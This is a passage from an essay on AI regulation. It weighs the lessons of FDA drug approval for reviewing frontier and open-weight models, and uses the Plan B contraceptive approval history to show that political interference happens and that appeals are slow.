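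The comparison with drugs is limited in two ways. Delay is a bigger drawback for AI, because a year's wait would outlast the few months' lead that closed models have over open-weight ones. This favours quick reviews or none. The worst losses from AI may also be far greater. A bad drug mainly harms the people who take it, and the FDA can stop its sale while the harm is still growing, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. This favours careful reviews, especially for open weights.

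The FDA's history also includes political interference. In 2003 the maker of Plan B, an emergency contraceptive, applied to sell it without a prescription. The agency's scientific advisers supported the application, but officials under President George W. Bush delayed it and then allowed only limited sales. In 2011 the health secretary under President Barack Obama overruled the FDA when it wanted to remove the last age limit. In 2013 a federal judge found that the secretary's decision was "politically motivated" and ordered the agency to lift the limit. The statute and the courts eventually corrected the abuse, as Ball would hope, but it took ten years. Frontier models often have a commercial life of less than a year, so an appeal against blocking one would have to finish within weeks to be useful.
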